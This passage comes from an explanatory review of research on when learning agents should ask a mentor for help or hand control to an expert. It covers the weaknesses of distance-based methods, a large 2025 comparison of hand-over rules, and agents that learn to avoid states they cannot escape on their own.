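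Methods that measure distance have a serious problem if the agent's description of a level leaves out the coin, because a level with the coin in a new place then looks familiar. Local generalisation fails, since the mentor's action in one level may be wrong in another that looks the same to the agent. The theorem assumes that the agent measures distances perfectly, and Plaut and colleagues call this a major open problem.

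In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison of 23 methods in 19 simulated environments, including mazes, video games and robot-arm tasks. They evaluated more than 2,600 rules for when to hand over control. The agent trained without the expert and was then tested under changed conditions, where each round of help reduced its score. At the largest penalty for help, an agent that always left the work to the expert would score about zero.

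No method was consistently the best, and all performed well below a reference rule trained under the test conditions. Danesh and colleagues chose a rule without access to those conditions by using the agent in place of the expert and a less trained version of it in place of the learner. This way of choosing worked well, so they attribute the remaining gap to the methods, which considered only simple kinds of rule.

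In *When to Ask for Help*, agents learned to detect and avoid states they couldn't leave by themselves, and asked for help if they entered one anyway. They needed less training and fewer interventions than agents using earlier methods. But this works only if somebody can get the agent out, which is impossible in the traps that delegation is meant to avoid.
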